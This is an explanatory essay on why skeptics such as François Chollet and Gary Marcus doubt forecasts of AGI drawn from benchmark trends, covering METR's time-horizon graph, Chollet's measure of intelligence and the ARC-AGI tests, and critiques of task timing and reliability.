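# Why Chollet, Marcus and other skeptics distrust forecasting AGI from benchmark trends

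## How benchmark trends are turned into AGI forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, but definitions differ. Some researchers mean a machine that could do most of the work people are now paid to do. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, and his group mean a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

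Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by plotting AI test scores against time and extending the trend. Chollet, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and other researchers think this inference is unsound, though their reasons differ.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. They usually want to learn how well a system generalizes, meaning how well it does on tasks that differ from those in its training. Contamination occurs when the test questions, their answers or close variants of them are in the training data. A model can then score well from memory, which makes its score an unreliable measure of generalization. A benchmark saturates when scores come so near the maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones.

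### METR's time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long-term trends because models saturate them. A test that was hard enough for the models of 2019 is too easy to measure those of 2025, and scores on different tests have no common unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed human working time as the unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

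To measure it, they assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. A typical eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

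METR then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and METR paid them bonuses for success and speed on the main set of software tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate themselves.

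Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. They worked through a harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task and carries out its actions. METR scored each run automatically as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve for each model:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it equals one half when its input is zero. The input is zero when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon in the study, h was 59 minutes, but the curve reached 80% success only at about 15 minutes. Since the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it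 also implies roughly 20% success on tasks of nearly four hours.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. A straight line on this plot means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Extending the line, they projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. This date depends far more on the slope than on the exact level of the horizons. If every horizon in the study were ten times too long, the date would be later by a little over three doublings, or about two years.

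### The 2026 update

The task suite then began to saturate. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, carried a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Harder tasks are expensive to make, largely because people have to be timed on them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

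METR added longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Using these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. It also reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace of doubling, horizons would reach one month around September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 paper.

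Results were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

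### Why forecasters trust the line

Forecasters rely heavily on this graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Some forecasters derive a date directly from the slope. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, says that growth of about tenfold a year suggests a median of three years to AGI, though its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027.

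Much of the confidence comes from how regular the trend has been. Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon grew from a few seconds at most to about an hour, a factor of more than a thousand, and an exponential curve fitted that growth much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2023 onwards and left out the very short tasks, they got a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and for failed human attempts. Individual horizons changed a good deal, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

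Kwa and colleagues also checked whether progress was confined to tidy problems. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or the need to coordinate in real time. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. That is decent evidence against a plateau on slightly messier tasks, but it is limited because no task scored above 8 out of 16, and writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

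A trend line is also easier to check against later results than a general impression of where AI is going. If a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 doubled every seven months, it would reach about seven hours in November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the original forecast seems to have been too low by a factor of nearly four. The 2024 models alone had already suggested faster growth, with a doubling time of 104 days, but Kwa and colleagues thought that period was too short to extrapolate from. The original trend line would have worked as a cautious forecast, but was too low as a best guess.

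Intuition has often predicted progress less accurately than trend extrapolation. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) described arguments, which had seemed fairly compelling, that the horizon would jump in 2025, reaching perhaps eight hours by August. These arguments were based on much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. There was no jump, though progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, with the horizon doubling around every 135 days.

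In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, after a new model had measured about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Judging by the November measurements, her first forecast looks close and the second far too high. The change of task suite makes this comparison less reliable too, and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to settle the question.

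These cases support only the modest claim that forecasters do better to start from the trend than from a story about why this year will be different. They don't show which stretch of the trend to extend, and that choice matters because doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months soon produce very different forecasts.

### METR's own caveats

In January 2026 one of the 2025 paper's main authors published a note through METR on how people misread the graph. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by the human labour they would replace, not how long an AI can work unattended, and models that succeed usually finish much faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do every two-hour job. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third. Some work is worth automating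 only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at that level.

The individual estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. Those for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Still, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, each starting from a different level.

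The note's author was most doubtful about very long horizons. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. An AGI might have an infinite horizon, in which case growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The size of that speed-up is almost unknown, and in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumption about it can by itself move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The author still stood by the slope of the long-run trend and the 2030 date that a straight extrapolation gave for month-long tasks.

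In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a machine. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models were crossing that flat stretch around 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent speed then probably came from using human time as the scale. Outside that stretch, the relation between human time and difficulty is close to the one METR assumed, which is fairly reassuring for anyone extrapolating from the longer tasks.

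### From the line to AGI

A forecast of AGI from a graph like this one takes three steps, and it is possible to accept one while rejecting the next.

1. The score measures a real ability. METR's support for this step is that people have done the same tasks under similar conditions, that most of the tasks are private, which makes contamination less likely, and that reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

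2. The trend will continue. Here the evidence is the regularity of the past, together with whatever reason there is to think its causes will last. One of those causes is scaling, the practice of improving models by increasing computing power, data and model size. The graph cannot show how long that will go on working.

3. Ability on the tested tasks amounts to general ability. This step takes the forecaster furthest from the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is therefore easiest to apply. On real work the picture is less flattering: Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds far shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal data than the extrapolations imply, and none of the six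 models that Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices met the standard for an employee.

Researchers who suspect contamination or inflated scores dispute that the score measures a real ability. Marcus disputes both that the trend will continue and that success on the tested tasks shows general ability. Chollet concentrates on the second of these claims because he thinks skill on a test is not intelligence.

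## Chollet's case that skill on tests is not intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then working at Google, argued that AI researchers kept comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games, and mistaking high scores for progress towards general intelligence. If developers know the task in advance, they can get a high score by building knowledge of it into the system or by training the system on unlimited examples. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at tasks that are new to it.

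Chollet's main historical example is chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need most of human reasoning to play chess well, because people use planning, memory and learning to play it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves and using knowledge its engineers had built in. The engineers had learned how to make a chess program, but neither the program nor the method was much use beyond similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things too. Deep Blue's skill doesn't support that conclusion, because engineers programmed the skill into it.

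Chollet thinks the same problem affects systems that learn from data. A program could store every situation it has met in a video game, together with a good move, and handle a new situation by repeating the move stored with the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but its ability to generalize would never improve. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

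### Levels of generalization

Chollet ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game doesn't generalize at all, since it never faces a situation it hasn't already covered. A classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs shows local generalization, because it handles new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, could do this, and that deep learning had reached only the local level.

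He also requires that the task be new to the developers. An engineer can solve an IQ-test puzzle and write the solution into a program. The program will then pass the test, but the engineer has done all the thinking. Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't solve this problem if developers know the tasks and can prepare for each one.

This objection applies to METR's graph even if no model has seen the test questions. Developers train their models heavily on the kind of software work that METR tests, so time horizons could lengthen because models have become better at learning or because they have had more training on similar work. We can't tell which from the trend line alone.

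### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. His formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

I = Avg_T [ ω · θ · Σ_C p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Avg_T is an average over all the tasks T in a chosen scope, such as the tasks that people can learn. The other terms can differ from task to task:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that whoever does the measuring places on reaching it.
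- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system up to θ, and p(C) is its probability. Σ_C adds up the results for all such curricula. If the system reaches θ only half the time, the probabilities add up to one half and its score falls accordingly.
- GD is generalization difficulty, or how much the solution requires beyond what the training and the system's starting knowledge supply. It lies between 0 and 1.
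- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the amount of new and relevant information that the system receives during training.

Suppose two systems reach the same score on one task, with ω, θ and p(C) set to 1 for simplicity. The task has a generalization difficulty of 0.5 for both, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first system needs experience of 0.9, so its intelligence is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The second needs experience of 0.1, so its intelligence is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally, but on Chollet's measure the second is five times as intelligent.

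To define GD, P and E exactly, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a piece of data s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when r is available as input. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, R the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and B the system before training. Then:

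GD = H(S | R, B) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | B)] / H(S)

To measure experience, Chollet adds up how much each new piece of data during training shortens the program still needed to produce S, and again divides by H(S). GD is close to zero for a system that starts with nearly the whole solution, such as a chess program with all its knowledge built in. Its intelligence is therefore also close to zero, however well it plays.

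Nobody can calculate these quantities, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every piece of data. Chollet hoped that researchers would eventually develop a computable approximation. In the meantime, he offered a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical stand-in. A score on ARC is the share of puzzles that a system solves. Chollet acknowledged that the test did not quantify generalization difficulty, so the score does not measure I.

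### The grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and 2

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of colored input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output.

In one puzzle, each input contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. Suppose it moves three squares down in the first example and five squares to the right in the second. The rule "move towards the blue shape until they touch" explains both examples, while "move down three squares" explains only the first. The solver then applies the rule to a new input, choosing the size of the output grid and filling in every square. One wrong square makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed three attempts.

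The puzzles use no language or factual knowledge. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people seem to be born with. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as a grasp of small numbers and simple geometry. Since every puzzle has its own rule, remembering the answer to one should not help much with another. Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and kept 200 hidden so that developers could not solve those themselves and program in the answers.

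In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2. It kept the grids but made the reasoning deeper, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on the third version. A puzzle might require several rules in sequence, or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training to make sure that every puzzle was solvable.

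### The games: ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a way to select a square. The games come without instructions, and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players must explore each game, discover what counts as winning and carry what they learn into harder levels. The foundation tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

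Only 25 of the games are public, and the other 110 are in two hidden sets. The hidden games are harder and are designed to work differently from the public ones, because the foundation believed that leading models had trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling the earlier tests. The foundation's official results also exclude any harness made for these games, because a model using one such harness almost solved one public game but scored zero on another.

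To check that two games were different enough, the designers used a test similar to Chollet's use of program length. They asked whether one program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level that it completes, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the formula:

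level score = (human moves / model moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that takes 20 moves scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalize systems that find the answer by trying everything, and it caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median number of moves humans take, so the model in the 1% example would normally run out of moves before it finished.

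The human baseline has changed since the launch. At first it was the number of moves the second-best person took on their first attempt. By the report of April 20, 2026, it was the "upper-median" number among people who completed the level, which is the third-best if four or five people did. This makes the test somewhat easier for models. If the second-best person took 20 moves and the upper-median person took 25, a model that took 50 would score 16% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

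Even the new baseline does not measure an average person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize announced that humans score 100%, but this means only that each game is solvable by humans. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished it.

Counting moves brings the test closer to the 2019 definition, since moves are a rough measure of the experience a system needs. But the score still doesn't account for priors or for reasoning between moves. A model could do well because it learns efficiently or because its training has already covered similar games. The hidden sets make the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

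### What this means for timelines

Chollet argues that skill can grow without any improvement in the ability to learn. Growing skill is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, though this doesn't mean that AGI is far away.

He applied this to trend lines in June 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about scaling in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet replied that scaling laws relate computing power to benchmark performance, and that models could pass the benchmarks of the time by memorizing patterns of reasoning. He therefore considered larger models more skilled and more useful, but no more intelligent. He expected scaling deep learning to keep bringing benefits, but not to produce AGI.

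Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new to it. Patel asked whether a model that reached 80% on ARC within a year would put the field on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet answered, provided the model hadn't trained on material designed to anticipate the test.

Also in 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as criticism of the industry's overindulgence in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The remark implies that AGI could have come sooner if researchers had worked on other things, though it isn't a forecast.

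He later distinguished more sharply between ways of improving models. In the conference talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". By then he accepted that models that reason at length before answering had some ability to adapt. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted in 2025, he described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic test of this ability he could design, so passing it was only a first step.

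*ARC-AGI-3*, the 2026 report on the benchmark's third version, lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer and is much more optimistic about automation than he was in 2024. He told Patel that year that there would be more software engineers in five years, and that an employer would probably notice on the first day that a new programmer was a language model. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. But it also says that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" are well outside our reach.

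The report's explanation is that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a way to check answers exactly. If that is right, progress will come field by field as companies pay for the data and the checking. Fast progress in programming would then be little help in predicting when models will master a field that has neither, and even less help in predicting when they will learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

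### Objections to the definition

The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* welcomes Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning but doubts that it captures the whole of the "sprawling intuitive notion". Chollet might not disagree, since he offered the definition as a useful guide for research and said that others could be valid.

A more serious objection for forecasting is that results may matter more than efficiency. Patel asked Chollet to imagine a company that records the screens of all remote workers, trains a model on the recordings and replaces everyone. He asked why anyone should care that the model memorized the work if it produces trillions of dollars of value. Chollet agreed that memorization could automate almost anything in a world that never changed. But he argued that people need intelligence because the world changes, and no amount of training can cover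 everything that might happen.

How much this matters depends on how much novelty a job contains, which we can't learn from the definition. Chollet's example of a job full of novelty was software development, but the success of coding agents suggests he overestimated how much of it AI would be unable to do. Forecasters who adopt Chollet's definition of AGI can't extrapolate from skill, but those who define AGI as the ability to do most paid work can, even if they accept everything he says about intelligence, as long as the tested tasks resemble that work.

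Patel also suggested that training on more data might make models better learners. Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a dictionary and a grammar book supplied to it. Chollet assumed that it was reusing patterns from its training data, and said that if models could learn that efficiently, they would do well on ARC. Yet his formula is compatible with Patel's view and does not rule out language models in advance. It counts only task-relevant knowledge as priors, so a model could know an enormous amount and still score highly if it learned a truly unfamiliar task from a few examples.

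Finally, ARC may test a narrow skill. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, argues that the puzzles require a model that can handle images, and that models did badly mainly because they had seen few visual puzzles in training. Chollet told Patel that reading the grids was not the obstacle, because they are small and easy to turn into text, and models coped well with variations of puzzles they had trained on. He was less confident about the second point, and conceded that a developer could probably get a high score by generating hundreds of millions of similar puzzles.

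The games are more varied than the puzzles, but they are also abstract problems on a colored grid. In 2019 Chollet wrote that one of ARC's weaknesses was that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict success at anything else. Without that evidence, a low score could mean that a model is bad at learning new things or only that it is bad at this kind of problem.

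## Marcus and other critics of the trend lines

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and fail, often unpredictably, on cases further away. His evidence included an early experiment in which he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would guess that the output is always the same as the input, and would copy odd numbers too. The network got the odd numbers wrong, because the last digit of a correct answer had always been 0 in training.

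Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a far larger scale. More data and computing power increase the range of cases that resemble something in training, so scores rise, but nothing guarantees that the next increase will cover the cases that are still missing. In 2012 he wrote in The New Yorker that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. A program that contains the rule "copy the input" can handle odd numbers without having seen any.

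### The 2022 essay and what followed

Marcus's best-known attack on scaling is his Nautilus essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which he discussed a month later in Tech Policy Press' *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance, were only observations and might stop holding. He thought returns might already be diminishing.

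The essay came out in March 2022. METR dates GPT-3.5 to the same month and puts its time horizon at 36 seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes a year later, and by November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues were measuring up to 27 hours, 2,700 times GPT-3.5's horizon. The task sets differ, but that can't explain so large an increase.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. That is partly fair. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, and those models owe much to reinforcement learning as well as to size. But reinforcement learning trains the same kind of neural network, so the speedup doesn't simply vindicate symbolic AI. The essay's title was also badly wrong if read as a forecast of what AI could do by 2026.

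Marcus was responding, in the May post and on X, to METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. He said people who extended the trend line were committing the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but if it kept doing so, it would weigh a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. He suggested that AI progress might run into shortages of energy or chips, or that training aimed at software tests might stop producing gains.

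Marcus is right that the doubling must end, but we can't tell from his argument when it will. We know when babies' growth slows because we have watched other babies grow, and we have no such record for AI. His argument was just as valid in March 2025, when the horizon was one hour, and the horizon has since doubled about every 4.2 months. From 27 hours, one working month is fewer than three doublings away. His argument is a much better objection to forecasts that need ten or twenty more doublings.

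### Whether time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks. One they admired is to write software that matches payments arriving in different currencies and time zones, which took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. But they rejected the graph's vertical axis because they thought the time a task takes was a poor guide to how hard it is. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer. They guessed that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would succeed half the time on both. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then depend on which tasks METR happened to choose.

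*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar point about great achievements. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's feat was three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

These examples show that time is not a universal scale of difficulty. METR's forecast depends only on longer tasks usually being harder for models, among tasks of the kind it tests. The data support this. A reader who reanalysed them without the very short tasks found that human time still explained about half of the variation in models' success rates, compared with 83% when those tasks were included. Fithian's reanalysis also found a relation close to the one METR assumed, apart from the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. Human time is therefore a rough but usable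 measure of difficulty for software tasks. It is of little use for songwriting, another of Marcus and Davis's examples, since Bob Dylan could finish a song in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years.

The choice of unit also affects how dramatic the progress looks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 75% of METR's tasks and OpenAI's o3, released about seven months earlier, on about 66%. The difference is nine percentage points, but Opus 4.5's time horizon is three times as long as o3's. Both comparisons are accurate, and neither shows whether Opus 4.5 is three times as capable more broadly.

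### Too few tasks and too few people

In *How to game the METR plot*, the AI researcher Shashwat Goel counted the tasks behind the most recent part of the graph. During 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because the model failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons. Because METR had published the topics of its tasks, a company could also lengthen its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies were already doing for commercial reasons.

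Goel also suspected that METR's logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves gave an exponential too, because the task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. Another reader estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got a similar trend with wider error bars. Goel's criticism therefore casts more doubt on any single model's estimated horizon than on the slope of the trend.

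Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, objected to METR's data on human performance. METR found its 140 engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. The timings for its 97 main software tasks come from 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR paid by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks most people had a reason to work slowly. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, draws on METR's own account to conclude nearly the opposite, that the payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a more profitable task.

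Witkin's better evidence comes from a small experiment on METR's own code. The engineers who maintained the code solved problems in it 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders METR had hired. If specialists are the right comparison, the published time horizons are much too long.

Forecasters usually answer that the slope matters more than the level. If every timing is too long by the same factor, the line moves down but the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with the length of the task, because an expert can't save much time on a job that takes a minute. Suppose specialists are no faster on one-minute tasks and ten times faster on 16-hour tasks, with their advantage growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. Each measured doubling is then worth two-thirds of a doubling in specialist time. A doubling time of 7 months becomes 10.5 months, and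 one of 3.6 months becomes 5.4. This would delay any forecast considerably, but growth would still be exponential. ErnestScribbler's robustness check allowed for uncertainty in the timings but doesn't rule out this kind of bias.

Witkin also considers the tasks unrealistic. A computer scores all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. On the messier half of the longer tasks, no model in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. That would have made the models look less capable, but it would not have shown slower progress, since success rates on short tasks rose as much in the messier half as in the tidier one.

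### The price of reliability

In the May post, Marcus mainly objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He says the central problem with generative AI is reliability, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR demanded 80% or 95%. How much this matters depends on the use. A tool that often fails can still be very useful to a programmer who checks every result, but not to a company that sends its output straight to customers.

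We can use METR's curve to estimate how much shorter the horizon gets when we require a higher success rate. On that curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of roughly 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and 60/15 is also 4, so β is about 1. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which gives a horizon of 60/99 minutes, or about 36 seconds. Ho did the same calculation and got under a minute.

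The table shows how long each stricter horizon would take to reach one hour if all of them doubled at the same pace.

| Required success rate | Horizon now | Doublings needed | Delay if doubling takes 3.6 months | Delay if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 0 | None | None |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 4.2 | 15 months | 30 months |
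| 99% | 36 seconds | 6.6 | 24 months | 46 months |

So at the 2026 pace, even requiring 99% reliability delays the forecast by only about two years. People don't meet that standard on METR's tasks either. Ho notes that the human testers succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks, though they often failed because they lacked the expertise or got bored.

The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape, but there are signs that it hasn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours and 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 63 minutes, a ratio of nearly 14. Over about a year, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every three months, while the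 80% horizon took a little under six months to double.

By the same formula, the 99% horizon would have fallen from 36 seconds to about nine. Models are unlikely to have become less reliable on very short tasks while improving so much on long ones. METR has too little data at the 99% level, and it changed its tasks during the year. The 80% figures are less speculative, though, and if they are right, the delay is getting longer, which supports Marcus better than the low bar itself does.

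Data from real work support the same conclusion. Naam found that estimates of the 80%-success time horizon based on METR's graph were 33 times the horizon OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so closing the gap would take 18 months at the current pace. But it would probably take longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

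In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured reliability on questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that makes random mistakes 3% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

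The result fits Marcus's view that AI systems do remarkable things and then fail at something trivial. But Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model in a trial group had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The best models were far more consistent than the small, fast ones, the weakest of which scored 19% on the strict measure. This suggests that reliability improves as models get better.

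### Software is not everything

Marcus and Davis's last objection was that METR tested only software tasks, while people on social media applied the trend to all of human thought. Ho, crediting Tamay Besiroglu, warns that a similar graph based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or even days, though the conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative. His modern example is OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. Its tasks took people about two minutes, yet the best systems scored just over 40% when the software horizon was about an hour. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, largely agreed with Ho and added that the rate of improvement also varied significantly between fields.

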